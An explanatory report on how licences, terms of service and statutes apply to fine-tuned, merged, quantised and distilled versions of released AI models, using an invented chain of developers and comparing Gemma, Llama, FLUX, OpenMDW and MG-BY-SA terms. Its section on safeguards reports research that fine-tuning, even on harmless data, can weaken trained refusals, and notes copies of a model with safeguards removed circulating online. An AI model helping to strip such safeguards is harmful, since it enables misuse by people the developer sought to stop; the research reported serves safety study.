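# Governing modified versions of released AI models: licence terms, release conditions and the law on fine-tuned derivatives

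## How released models are modified and what release conditions are

People make modified versions of an AI model by training it further, combining it with another model, compressing it, or training a new model to imitate it. Organisations that want a specialised model commonly modify an existing one because training a leading general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The original developer has usually tested its model, trained it to refuse some requests and set conditions on its use. Those tests cover only the original, and a modified version can behave differently. The person who modified it may also never have dealt with the developer. Developers and lawmakers therefore have to decide which of the original model's conditions apply to modified versions.

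What a person can change in a model depends on their access to its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that are set in training and turn an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and other people use the model through a service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides access into seven levels, from closed to open. At the first, outsiders have no access to the model. The next three are access through an application such as a chatbot, access through a programming interface (API), and access through an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model without seeing its weights. The last three are downloadable weights, as with Meta's Llama 4; weights with training data and code, under use restrictions; and the same materials without restrictions. Most developers who publish weights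 keep back the training code and data, and some, including Meta, attach restrictive licences, although people often call every downloadable model "open source".

Release conditions are everything a developer requires or does when it makes a model available: the licence, the usage policy, the controls on access and the tests before release. The developer of a closed model can revise its conditions later because every request still passes through its servers. Once weights are published, nobody can recall them, and the developer cannot make users adopt a corrected version. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, the main public hub for models, can take a file down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can go on using it or post it elsewhere.

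### One model, four parties

In an invented case, a developer called Alder trains a language model with eight billion weights. Alder teaches the model to refuse requests for help with crimes, tests it, and publishes the weights under a licence that lists forbidden uses. Birch, a software firm, downloads the model, fine-tunes it on several thousand letters about tenancy disputes so that it drafts such letters well, and uploads the result. Cedar, a hobbyist, compresses Birch's model to fit on a laptop and republishes it under a new name. Dogwood, a company, builds Cedar's version into its housing-advice app and adds written instructions and a searchable library of housing law.

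Alder's model is the base model, and Birch and Cedar have each made a derivative of it. Dogwood's status is less clear because it has not changed the model's weights. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another actor's model by fine-tuning, scaffolding (software built around a model) or other techniques, and excludes firms that use a model as it stands. Dogwood's status under this definition depends on whether its instructions and library amount to scaffolding.

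Nobody in this chain has acted in bad faith. But Alder has had no contact with Cedar or Dogwood, Dogwood may not know whose model its app is built on, and the test results on Alder's web page are for a model that Dogwood's customers never use.

If Alder had kept its model closed and sold fine-tuning as a service, Birch would have sent its letters to Alder, which would have run the training on its own machines. Birch would have had access to the tuned model but not its files, so Cedar would have had nothing to compress. Dogwood could have used the model only through an account with Alder or through a service that Birch ran on top of it.

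### What each modification leaves of the original

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways of altering a trained model. It notes that practitioners use "fine-tuning" for updating every weight, for updating some layers while the rest stay fixed, and for training a small add-on. These three methods leave different amounts of the original model unchanged, which matters when a rule refers to copies of the weights.

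In full fine-tuning, the modifier continues training the model on new data and can change every weight. If θ is the original weights, the new weights are θ + Δ, where Δ is the change produced by the extra training. The new model has the same structure and number of weights as the original. Its weights replace the original values but keep most of what they encoded, which is why Birch's model can write grammatical English, as Alder's could. Someone with both files can recover Δ exactly by subtracting the original weights from the new ones.

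An adapter adds new weights instead of changing the original ones. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes it as splitting the weight update into two thin matrices while the base weights stay frozen. For a block of weights W, the adapted model computes with W + BA, and training adjusts only B and A. A square block 4,096 weights on a side contains about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) needs 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The original weights remain present and unaltered whenever the model runs, but the adapter file contains none of them and is useless without them. Birch could therefore publish only this small file and tell users to download Alder's base model themselves. Birch could also add BA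 into W and publish one complete set of weights, which would then look like the product of full fine-tuning.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same structure by arithmetic, without any training. The simplest method is a weighted average, αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two parent models and α, between 0 and 1, sets the share of each. A variant, task arithmetic, takes the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and its base and adds it to the weights of another model. Nobody can separate the parents' weights from the merged file alone. A merged model can have several parents under different licences.

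Cedar quantised Birch's model, which means it stored each weight at lower precision. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. At four bits, a weight can take only sixteen values, and a scale factor shared across a group of weights restores roughly the right range. Eight billion weights then take up a little over four gigabytes instead of about 16. Each weight in Cedar's model is a rounded version of the corresponding weight in Birch's, and the lost precision cannot be recovered from the rounded weights. Cedar did no further training and did not intend to change the model's behaviour, although rounding can change some of its answers.

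Distillation is the form of modification least like copying. One model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs or internal signals of another, the teacher. Afdideh and colleagues class the student as a new model, and it contains none of the teacher's weights. It may well contain another developer's weights, however, because a student can be built on an existing base model. Such a student takes its weights from the base model and much of its behaviour from the teacher. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, has published distilled models of this kind. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that they carry both the permissive MIT licence and the licence terms of the base models.

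Prompts, settings and retrieval from a document library, which is what Dogwood added, customise a model without changing its weights. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) ranks techniques by how far they customise a model, with these at the low end, fine-tuning higher and distillation highest. It treats any output as the joint product of the original developer and whoever customised the model, and therefore advises keeping a copy of the base version. If the modified model gives a harmful answer and the base model does not under the same test, the modification probably introduced the fault.

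### How fine-tuning affects safeguards

Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and other measures that a developer uses to prevent harmful use of a model. Those that depend on training are stored in the weights, and further training can weaken them. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration using Meta's downloadable Llama-2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. People who wanted to remove the safeguards could do so with modest fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened them, though to a lesser extent. The second finding changed the policy problem, because a rule aimed at people with bad intentions would not cover a firm like Birch.

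More recent findings are mixed. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and reports large changes in measured safety after harmless fine-tuning. Often a model improved on one safety test and got worse on another. Part of this disagreement may come from how safety is measured. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four fairly small models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe requests. Harmful answers generally became more common early in training and rarer later. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as when they started, one had improved, and only the smallest was worse on average. Some of the apparent harm was spurious, because models trained to answer multiple-choice or yes/no questions gave the same clipped answers to the safety questions, and the automated judge marked many of these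 meaningless replies as unsafe.

A fine-tuned model is not necessarily more dangerous than its parent, but the evidence does rule out treating the parent's test results as a description of the derivative. Somebody has to test again. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) think the party that did the fine-tuning, here Birch, is typically best placed to do so because the change is in its copy. But Williams and colleagues note that downstream developers may lack the access or information they need to find the risks they have created, while the original developer cannot predict every modification others will make.

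### Licence, policy, contract and statute

A licence is permission from someone who holds rights in a work. Copying a copyrighted work without permission infringes the copyright. The licence permits copying on stated conditions, and a person who ignores them may lose the permission. An open-source software licence can therefore apply to people who never signed it. Chae and colleagues describe it as a public grant that takes effect without any act of assent. On this reasoning, Alder's licence could apply to Cedar, whom Alder has never heard of. But the reasoning depends on copyright in the model weights, which is uncertain. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that model weights are probably not copyrightable, since they can be seen as purely functional, and that a traditional open-source licence means little without copyright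 behind it. The licence's terms might still work as a contract, but a contract needs parties who have agreed to it. There is no settled precedent on the point.

An acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses. It is generally binding only when a licence or contract incorporates it, as Meta's Llama licence does. Many developers have no such policy, or have one that no licence or contract incorporates. Among the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, Chae and colleagues found an explicit licence for 85% and an acceptable use policy for 21%. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither the licences nor the model cards (the pages describing each model) refer to it. Most of the Qwen models in the sample carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights to use, modify and pass on the work. Chae and colleagues conclude that a separate list of prohibitions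 is hard to reconcile with such a grant, and that the grant will often prevail.

Terms of service are a contract between a company and its customers. Newman and Sawicki (2026) observe in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that AI firms typically require users to agree to lengthy terms before they get access, and that very few users read them. These terms are the main legal instrument for a closed model, and the company can enforce them by closing a user's account, but they bind only those who deal with the company. If Birch posts a closed model's answers online and a stranger trains a student model on them, the stranger has not agreed to the terms, and in Henderson and Lemley's analysis the restrictions do not transfer with the text.

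A statute applies, without any agreement, to anyone within its territory who fits its description, and a public authority or a court enforces it. It can therefore bind Cedar even if Cedar has never read Alder's licence, provided Cedar fits the description. The EU AI Act, for example, puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, broadly the party that develops it and markets it under its own name. Whether a party that develops only the last one per cent of a model counts as its provider is open to argument.

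Legislators can also require companies to include certain terms in their licences. California's AI Transparency Act, as enacted in 2024, requires a covered company that licenses its generative system to oblige the licensee, by contract, to keep the system able to mark its output as AI-generated. If the company learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley are generally wary of relying on private terms, because companies can also use them to hold back competitors and discourage honest research. They would rather have statutes separate good uses of AI from bad ones, and they accept that developers would then have even fewer tools against misuse.

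Each of these instruments raises two questions about the chain that began with Alder. The first is which modified versions a condition covers. The possibilities include Birch's full fine-tune, an adapter published alone, Cedar's rounded copy, and a student model that shares no weights with its teacher. The second is who must meet the condition, given that Alder knows the base model, Birch knows what it changed, and only Dogwood deals with the app's users.

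## What open-weight licences count as a derivative

Most open-weight licences attach conditions to the original model and to some of the things people make from it. How a licence defines those things determines whether Birch must pass on Alder's terms with its tenancy model, and whether the terms cover a student model that never contained any of Alder's weights. Copyright law has its own concept of a derivative work, but licence drafters can define "derivative" more widely or more narrowly, and several have left it undefined.

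Some open-weight licences define a derivative as a model that contains or alters the original weights, while others also include models trained on the original's outputs. The definition matters little under permissive licences such as MIT, because anyone who passes a model on has few obligations.

### Definitions based on the weights

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License*, in its original 2024 text, defines a "Derivative" of the image generator as a modified version of the model, "including but not limited to any customized or fine-tuned version thereof", any work based on the model, or any other derivative work. The definition excludes outputs, meaning the generated images. Every restriction on the original model also applies to derivatives, so a fine-tuned FLUX.1 [dev] stays non-commercial however much its maker has changed it.

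A separate clause forbids licensees to use outputs to train, fine-tune or distil a model that competes with FLUX.1 [dev]. If Birch trains a competing student model on FLUX images, it breaks its licence, but on the most natural reading the student is not a "Derivative". Birch therefore need not attach the FLUX terms to the student, and a later user such as Cedar receives it without them. The training ban binds only people who have accepted the licence, whereas the definition is meant to extend the terms to whoever later receives the model. The licence is also inconsistent about outputs, since one clause allows their commercial use and another bars commercial use of "any data produced by" the model.

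Meta's licence for Llama 4, dated April 2025, applies conditions to "derivative works" without defining the term. Anyone who distributes the model, a derivative work or a product containing either must supply a copy of the agreement and display the words "Built with Llama". A fine-tuned or quantised Llama is a derivative on any ordinary reading because its weights are adjusted or rounded versions of Llama's. Meta wrote a separate rule for outputs. A licensee who uses "any outputs or results of the Llama Materials" to train another model, and then distributes that model, must begin the model's name with "Llama". The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences barred licensees from using outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta replaced that ban with the naming rule in the Llama 3.1 licence, in July 2024. Each Llama version has its own licence, as the hosting company Baseten points out, so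 the terms on a fine-tune depend on which version its maker started from.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI also left "derivative works" undefined when it released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 under the MIT licence with one added condition. A company that uses the model "or any derivative works thereof" in a commercial product must display "Kimi K2.5" in the product once it has more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue. This licence does not cover later releases such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

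Amazon released Ergo, a coding model with 1.1 trillion weights, under its own licence on 1 December 2026. According to *Amazon Ergo* (2026), by the German news site KIberblick, licensees may fine-tune, modify, pass on and sell the model if they include the licence with every copy and follow Amazon's acceptable use policy. Versions with the safeguards removed were circulating on Hugging Face by the next day. KIberblick concludes that anyone who uses them breaches the licence, which implies that the terms apply to modified weights. The licence has no rule on training other models on Ergo's outputs, so a model trained that way would seem to fall outside it.

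It is less clear what counts as a derivative of Meta's largest open-weight model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), published on 15 October, announced the 816-billion-weight model under a new Muse Model License. The post describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, but it does not define a derivative. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a quantised copy for use on ordinary computers, carries the Muse Model License label, so Unsloth evidently assumed that Meta's terms still apply after compression. That is the uploader's reading, and it may not match the licence text. Readers also cannot infer the terms from the maker's name, because Meta had released a different model, Muse Glimmer, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence earlier in 2026, as Constellation Research's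 *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reported.

### Definitions that include models trained on outputs

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on 1 April 2026, define "Model Derivatives" much more widely. The term covers modifications to Gemma, works based on Gemma, and any other model created by "transfer of patterns of the weights, parameters, operations, or Output of Gemma" so that it performs similarly. Google gives distillation and training on synthetic data as examples of such transfer. Gemma's outputs are not themselves derivatives, but a model trained on them may be.

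Google has used this wording since at least April 2024, and its *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* repeat it for a set of medical models. The wording closely resembles the definition in the OpenRAIL licences, which broadly permit people to use and modify a model but forbid a list of uses. ByteDance applied one of these, the CreativeML Open RAIL++-M licence, to a group of image models in April 2024. The licence's definition covers any model that someone makes by transferring patterns from the licensed model's "weights, parameters, activations or output". Because it includes activations, the internal signals a model produces while running, it covers a student model trained on those signals without any finished answers.

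Both definitions depend on purpose, because the transfer must take place "in order to cause" the new model to perform similarly to the old one. A spam filter trained to recognise Gemma's writing would presumably fall outside them, since nobody built it to write like Gemma. So would a model whose makers scraped the web and picked up some Gemma text by accident. Suppose instead that Birch has Gemma write 5,000 tenancy letters and trains a small model on them. The small model performs much as Gemma does on tenancy letters but far worse on everything else. Neither definition specifies how wide a range of tasks the similarity must cover.

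When a student model counts as a derivative, its maker takes on the same duties as someone who fine-tunes the weights. Under the Gemma terms, Birch would have to give every recipient a copy of the agreement, mark modified files and include Google's use restrictions in its own licence as an enforceable provision. Birch could add its own terms if they did not conflict with Google's. OpenRAIL gives modifiers more freedom to choose a new licence for a derivative, but that licence must include at least the original use restrictions.

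Google has since moved away from this approach for its main open models. Its April 2026 terms refer readers elsewhere for Gemma 4, which it released that month under Apache 2.0, so a student model trained on Gemma 4's outputs carries none of the older conditions. Google's remaining requests mostly concern names. Its *Gemma model variant naming & attribution guidelines* ask people who publish variants of Gemma 4 to keep "gemma" out of the model's own name and put it afterwards in the repository path. Meta's Llama licence requires "Llama" at the start of the model's name. A developer who trained one model on material from both families would therefore have to begin its name with "Llama" and could mention Gemma only at the end of the path.

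### Permissive licences and OpenMDW

Apache 2.0, which the Apache Software Foundation wrote for software in 2004, defines "Derivative Works" as works based on the original whose modifications amount, as a whole, to "an original work of authorship". The definition excludes works that "remain separable from" the original. An adapter published without its base model is separable from it, so it is arguably not a derivative. A quantised copy involves no authorship, since a program does the rounding, but it closely resembles what the licence calls "Object form", meaning any form produced by mechanical transformation of the source.

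These distinctions matter less under the Apache licence than under Google's older terms. Anyone who distributes an Apache-licensed work, modified or not, must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark changed files, but may put different terms on their own version. The MIT licence doesn't define a derivative. It requires its notice to appear in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". Nobody has settled whether a fully fine-tuned model, in which every weight may have changed, contains a substantial portion of the original.

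The Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects, wrote OpenMDW because software licences don't fit models well. Its *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) explains that it may be unclear whether Apache 2.0 covers trained weights and what obligations apply to outputs. Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft contributed to the drafting, but a year later Amazon and Meta chose their own licences for Ergo and Muse Spark Open.

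In August 2026, Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body that decides which licences meet the Open Source Definition, to approve OpenMDW 1.1. The licence text in *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) grants permission to "deal in the Model Materials without restriction". Model Materials are the models and related data, documents and software that the recipient gets under the agreement. Anyone who distributes "any portion" of them must keep a copy of the licence and the applicable notices. The agreement doesn't define a derivative and has little need to, because a modifier has nothing else to pass on. It places no restriction or obligation on outputs. People who build on an OpenMDW model may also distil it, as Arcee AI tells its users in *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW 1.1*.

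NVIDIA is by far the largest adopter of OpenMDW. It announced on 28 May 2026 that future releases in four of its model families, Cosmos, Isaac GR00T, Ising and Nemotron, would use OpenMDW 1.1. Before that it had used two licences of its own. The first, last modified in October 2025, used the term "Derivative Models". Its replacement, released on 2 April 2026, used "Derivative Works" and disclaimed ownership of outputs (NVIDIA, 2026). Earlier models in the four families do not move to OpenMDW automatically, so two Nemotron models released a few months apart can carry different terms.

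By 31 August 2026, OpenMDW's promoters had counted 48 groups of model releases under the licence. The groups came from 12 publishers, and 30 were NVIDIA's. The count appears in *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, which the user cross (2026) posted on the licence's own website. The reviewers left out quantised copies made by third parties, which they regarded as the same model in another format. They also found a model from the Chinese institute BAAI whose page had at times listed one licence while the file in the repository contained OpenMDW.

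The OSI had not decided on the submission when Open Source For You reported on it in late August. According to Dolan, much of the discussion concerned a clause that ends the licence of anyone who sues over patents or copyright in the Model Materials. The OSI's discussion of whether a licence may impose conditions on distilled models had begun the previous December, over a different licence.

### MG-BY-SA and the argument over distillation

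The National University of Singapore's *ModelGo Attribution-ShareAlike License* (MG-BY-SA, 2025), drafted by Moming Duan, is a copyleft licence, which means that anyone who distributes a derivative must license it on the same terms. Software has had such licences for decades, but Josh Berkus, an OSI board member, knew of no earlier attempt to apply copyleft specifically to models.

The version the OSI was considering in late 2025 had a single category, "Derivative Materials", which covered ordinary modifications and any model made to behave like the original by transferring patterns from its weights, activations or outputs. Duan was responding to a press report that Meta had refined a closed model, Avocado, using Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. If the report was accurate, and Meta had trained Avocado on outputs to make it perform like both models, Google's terms for the older Gemma models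 would make Avocado a derivative, but most Qwen models carry Apache 2.0, which attaches no conditions to training on outputs.

Berkus asked the OSI's reviewers whether a licence with such a clause, which permits distillation but attaches conditions to it, can still be open source. He also asked whether copyright could give the clause any effect, given the precedents that let developers train on copyrighted material while ignoring its licence.

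Participants in *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, a discussion Berkus opened on the OSI's forum, concentrated on two rules of the Open Source Definition. Rule 6 forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour, and most who addressed it saw little conflict, because the clause under discussion leaves people free to use the model for anything. Rule 9 forbids a licence from restricting other software distributed alongside the licensed work. The objection under this rule was that a model's outputs resemble pictures drawn with a graphics program, and nobody would accept such a program as open source if its licence claimed control over every picture its users drew.

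The participant who defended the clause replied that it governs one use of outputs. A user may do anything with an individual answer. The duty to use the same licence applies only to someone who downloads the model, accepts the licence, trains a similar model on the outputs and then distributes that model. On this account the duty comes from the user's agreement, so it does not matter whether the outputs are copyrightable. This is a fair answer to the graphics analogy, but it narrows the clause considerably. The participant conceded that someone who queries the model through another company's service, or scrapes published answers, may never have seen the licence and so has agreed to nothing.

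Shuji Sado raised a related difficulty with a different proposed licence, which treats weights produced by a training program as a derivative of that program. Sado argues in *Total Reciprocity Public License (TRPL v1.0)* (2025) that where copyright law does not regard such weights as a derivative work, nobody can enforce the condition in the way open-source licences are usually enforced. However broadly a licence defines "derivative", the definition does not expand the licensor's existing rights.

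Duan accepted much of this and, in *Output derivatives clause* (2025), withdrew the licence from review on 15 December. He cited copyright law and the lack of a reliable way to verify that distillation has taken place. He still worried that large-scale distillation would push developers who now release models freely towards proprietary agreements that ban it. Berkus encouraged him to continue, if only to establish whether the idea was impossible.

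In April, Duan (2026) circulated a revised text in *Output derivatives clause* that separates two categories. "Derivative Materials" are improvements, modifications and derivative works, and the definition now excludes any model developed from outputs. "Extracted Models" are models the licensee creates "by transferring patterns from Output of the Model" in order to reproduce or approximate its behaviour. A licensee who distributes either must use MG-BY-SA and supply the model in a form suitable for further modification. Derivative Materials need a dated notice of the changes, and Extracted Models need a notice that they come from the outputs of a model under this licence. Duan acknowledged that the revised text does not fit the Open Source Definition, but offered it to developers who want to keep distilled models open.

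Separating the categories makes the licence clearer about what it covers. A reader can see that an Extracted Model contains none of the original weights, and later users would learn from the notice where its behaviour came from. But one of the problems that led Duan to revise the text remains. He complained that many datasets on Hugging Face are published without naming the model that generated them, and that other people then use them to train models under different licences. The revised conditions apply to people who distribute the model, a derivative or an extracted model, but not to someone who distributes only outputs. Birch could publish a million answers without any notice, and a stranger who trained on them would have no way to know that the licence existed.

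Duan also cites the coding company Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 without disclosing this, but the example supports a narrower point than he makes. Building on a downloaded model normally means training its weights further, which any weights-based definition of a derivative already covers. The case is an argument for disclosure, and that argument doesn't depend on distillation.

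### Five modified versions under four licences

The table compares how several licences classify the same modified versions, using the texts from Google, Black Forest Labs, Duan and Dolan. "Yes" means that the item counts as a derivative under the licence, or as an Extracted Model under MG-BY-SA. OpenMDW has no such category, so its column gives the condition that applies.

| Modified version | Gemma terms (April 2026) | FLUX.1 [dev] (2024) | MG-BY-SA (April 2026 draft) | OpenMDW 1.1 |
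|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter shipped alone | Probably: "works based on Gemma" | Probably: "work based on the FLUX.1 [dev] Model" | Probably: "improvements, modifications or derivative works" | None, if the file holds no "portion of the Model Materials" |
| Merged model | Yes: "modifications to Gemma" | Yes: "modified version" | Yes: "modifications" | Keep licence and notices for "any portion of the Model Materials" |
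| Quantised copy | Yes: "modifications to Gemma" | Yes: "modified version" | Yes: "modifications" | Keep licence and notices for "any portion of the Model Materials" |
| Student trained on outputs | Yes, if meant to "perform similarly to Gemma" | Probably not, but no training of a model "that is competitive" | Yes, as one of the "Extracted Models" | None: no "restrictions or obligations" on outputs |
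| Unmodified model with a search tool | Probably not, but a "hosted service" counts as distribution | Probably not: no "modified version" | Probably not, but a "hosted service" counts as distribution | Keep licence and notices if the model itself is passed on |

Of the versions that depend on the original weights, the adapter is the least certain to count as a derivative. Its file contains only the two thin matrices, so a definition limited to modified copies would not cover it. The phrase "works based on" probably covers it, since the adapter was trained against one particular model and does nothing without it. None of the four texts mentions adapters by name, but a drafter could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

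It makes little difference whether a quantised model is called a copy or a derivative, because Google and Duan each apply the same distribution conditions to both. Under OpenMDW, it remains unclear whether rounded weights are still a "portion" of the originals, so a cautious uploader would include the licence file.

In the last row, Dogwood left the weights unchanged and added a library of housing law. Dogwood has probably made no derivative under the Gemma terms, but it would still have to give its users notice of Google's restrictions and include them in its own terms, because Google defines distribution to include making Gemma "or its functionality" available through an online service. The FLUX licence defines distribution as providing a copy of the model or a derivative, which an app that returns only results does not obviously do. The licence would still limit Dogwood to non-commercial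 use.

In the OSI review of OpenMDW, Duan (2026) raised a concern about this kind of system. The licence's definition of Model Materials includes "associated data", and Duan argued that a search database holding verbatim pieces of a user's text would probably count as such data. A user who sued over the copying would then lose the licence to the model under the litigation clause. Dolan, answering a different objection in the same review, pointed out that the definition covers only artefacts "that are provided to you hereunder". On that reading, Dogwood's library falls outside the definition in the ordinary case, because it came from Dogwood and nobody supplied it under OpenMDW. Duan's concern has more force if a supplier offers a model and a filled database together under the licence.

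### When a merge has two parents

A merged model can be a derivative of each of its parent models, and none of the four licences sets a minimum share that a parent must contribute. If Cedar averages two models and gives the first a share of only 1%, the result still modifies the first model in the ordinary sense. Cedar therefore has to satisfy both models' licence terms, and whether that is possible depends on what those terms require of the merged model.

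When a merged model combines weights released under different licences, the stricter licence often prevails. Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 [schnell] under Apache 2.0 and FLUX.1 [dev] under a licence that limits any derivative to non-commercial use. The two models have the same structure, so people can average their weights. Apache 2.0 allows someone who modifies a work to place different terms on the new version as a whole, so Cedar could comply with both licences by publishing the merged model for non-commercial use with both sets of notices. Cedar could not offer it under Apache 2.0, because the rights to the [dev] portion pass directly from Black Forest Labs to each recipient and Cedar cannot widen them.

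Copyleft creates a conflict that this method cannot resolve. Suppose two developers, Elm and Fir, each fine-tune the same Apache-licensed base model. Elm publishes under MG-BY-SA, and Fir publishes under terms copied from Google's Gemma licence. A third developer, Cedar, merges the two models. Elm's licence requires Cedar to license the merged model "under the terms and conditions of this License", and those terms contain no list of forbidden uses. Fir's licence requires Cedar to include such a list as an enforceable provision. Cedar cannot comply with both licences, because adding the list would change Elm's terms and omitting it would breach Fir's.

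Cedar may still run the merged model privately, since MG-BY-SA's conditions apply only when someone distributes the model or offers it as an online service. To publish it, Cedar would need separate permission from Elm or Fir. Cedar could instead publish a recipe naming the two parents and the share of each. Each user would then download both parents and average them, holding a licence from each developer. ByteDance avoided the problem by keeping its FLUX-based and Stable Diffusion-based models as separate files in one repository and telling users which licence applied to which.

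Publishers do not always make clear which terms bind users. On one model page, NVIDIA states that the NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement governs use of the model, then lists Apache 2.0, the Gemma Terms of Use and the Gemma Prohibited Use Policy as "Additional Information". Users have to work out whether these items bind them or only record where the model came from, and it is safer to assume that they bind. In defending OpenMDW, Dolan said that a provider "can only grant the rights it holds or can pass through". A permissive licence on a derivative therefore cannot cancel conditions that the parent model's licence validly imposed.

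A distilled model can also fall under two licences. Some of DeepSeek's distilled models are built on Llama weights, so the Llama licence applies to them. Their teacher, DeepSeek's R1, adds no conflicting condition, because it is released under the MIT licence and DeepSeek expressly permits others to distil it. If the teacher had been an older Gemma model, Google's definition of a derivative would probably have covered the distilled models because of their training data, and their publisher would have had to comply with both Meta's and Google's terms.

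## Which safety terms pass to modified versions

Once a modified model counts as a derivative, its maker and later users must follow the licence's conditions for derivatives. Some are safety conditions, which limit what people may use the model for or forbid them to disable its safeguards. Others, such as the duty to enclose the licence, help the safety conditions reach the next recipient. Licences seldom set a standard for how a derivative must behave. For example, Alder's licence can forbid Birch to use the tenancy model for fraud without requiring Birch to check whether the model still refuses to help with fraud.

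### Use restrictions

A use restriction governs what people do with a model, while a safeguard affects what the model answers. Developers often aim both at the same harms. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), many developers describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method based on people's ratings of answers, as a way to make outputs that break their policies less likely. Meta's technical report on Llama 2 lists terrorism, human trafficking and unqualified medical advice among the risks Meta wanted this training to reduce. The list corresponds to the acceptable use policy in Llama 2's licence.

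Fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals, but it doesn't change the licence's use restrictions. If Birch's fine-tuning happens to remove the model's refusal to help forge a document, Alder's licence still forbids forgery. The restriction is then Alder's only remaining measure against that use, and it affects only people who know about it and intend to comply.

The CreativeML Open RAIL++-M licence applies the same list of forbidden uses to the model and its derivatives. The list includes giving medical advice and making fully automated decisions that adversely affect a person's legal rights. Birch would breach the licence by turning a model covered by it into an advice service for patients, however carefully a clinic had tested the result. The restrictions are the same whether a derivative is safer or more dangerous than its parent.

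### Flow-down clauses

Birch's promise to Alder does not bind Cedar. Flow-down clauses therefore require anyone who passes on a model to impose the same conditions on the recipient. Under Google's older Gemma terms and the OpenRAIL licences, Birch must bind Cedar to the use restrictions, and Cedar must then bind Dogwood. Each promise is between a supplier and its direct recipient. If Birch publishes its model without any terms, Cedar has promised nothing and may not know that there are conditions to pass on.

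Under the FLUX.1 [dev] licence, by contrast, anyone who passes on the model must supply a copy of the licence, and recipients get their rights directly from the original developer, Black Forest Labs. ByteDance's page asks people who want its FLUX-based models to agree to this licence, under which Black Forest Labs offers FLUX.1 [dev] for "non-commercial and non-production use". ByteDance therefore did not need to draft equivalent terms. If it had left the licence out, Black Forest Labs could still have argued that recipients had permission only under the FLUX.1 [dev] licence, although that argument depends on copyright in the weights.

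A policy copied word for word from the original model can fail to cover modified versions. The Hugging Face user frankaging published a demonstration of ReFT, a method that trains small adjustments to a model's internal signals without changing its weights. Its *Llama 2 and ReFT Model Acceptable Use Policy* was copied from Meta's policy for Llama 2. The heading names both models, but the text binds only those who "access or use Llama 2". That probably covers the demonstration, because the adjustments do nothing unless Llama 2 is running. The same wording would be a weaker basis for binding users of a fully fine-tuned model with a new name. Google avoided this problem by making its prohibited use policy cover "Gemma or Model Derivatives".

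The copied policy also links to Meta's website for the most recent version. If Meta changes the policy there, the copy that users of the derivative receive will differ from the version it links to.

Use restrictions can also reach users through the companies that host models. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that developers' custom contracts with cloud providers and other distributors often include such restrictions. Hosts usually have their own usage policies too. If Dogwood rents a model from a cloud company, it may therefore have to follow rules that are not in the model's licence. Those rules would no longer apply if Dogwood downloaded the weights and ran the model itself.

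### Notices, updates and termination

Many licences require a modifier to mark the files it has changed. Cedar can tell from this notice that Alder's test results may not describe Birch's model, but "Modified by Birch, March 2026" would be enough to satisfy the Apache licence. Cedar would find it far more useful to know that Birch had trained the model on tenancy letters and had not retested its refusals. Neither the Apache licence nor the older Gemma terms require Birch to disclose this.

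A few licences have tried to keep users on current versions. The original CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which accompanied the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. Such a duty suits derivatives badly because, unlike with ordinary software, an update can't simply replace a faulty file. If Alder corrects a fault in its base model, Birch can only bring the correction into its tenancy model by fine-tuning the corrected base model, or by adding its old weight changes to the new weights and testing whether the combination works. The licence also defined the model and its derivatives separately and applied the update duty only to the model, so Birch could argue that it had no duty to update. The later Open RAIL++-M version left the duty out.

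In its 2024 terms for Gemma, Google reserved the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believed someone was breaking the agreement. Google can restrict use of the model on its own service, but not use of downloaded weights.

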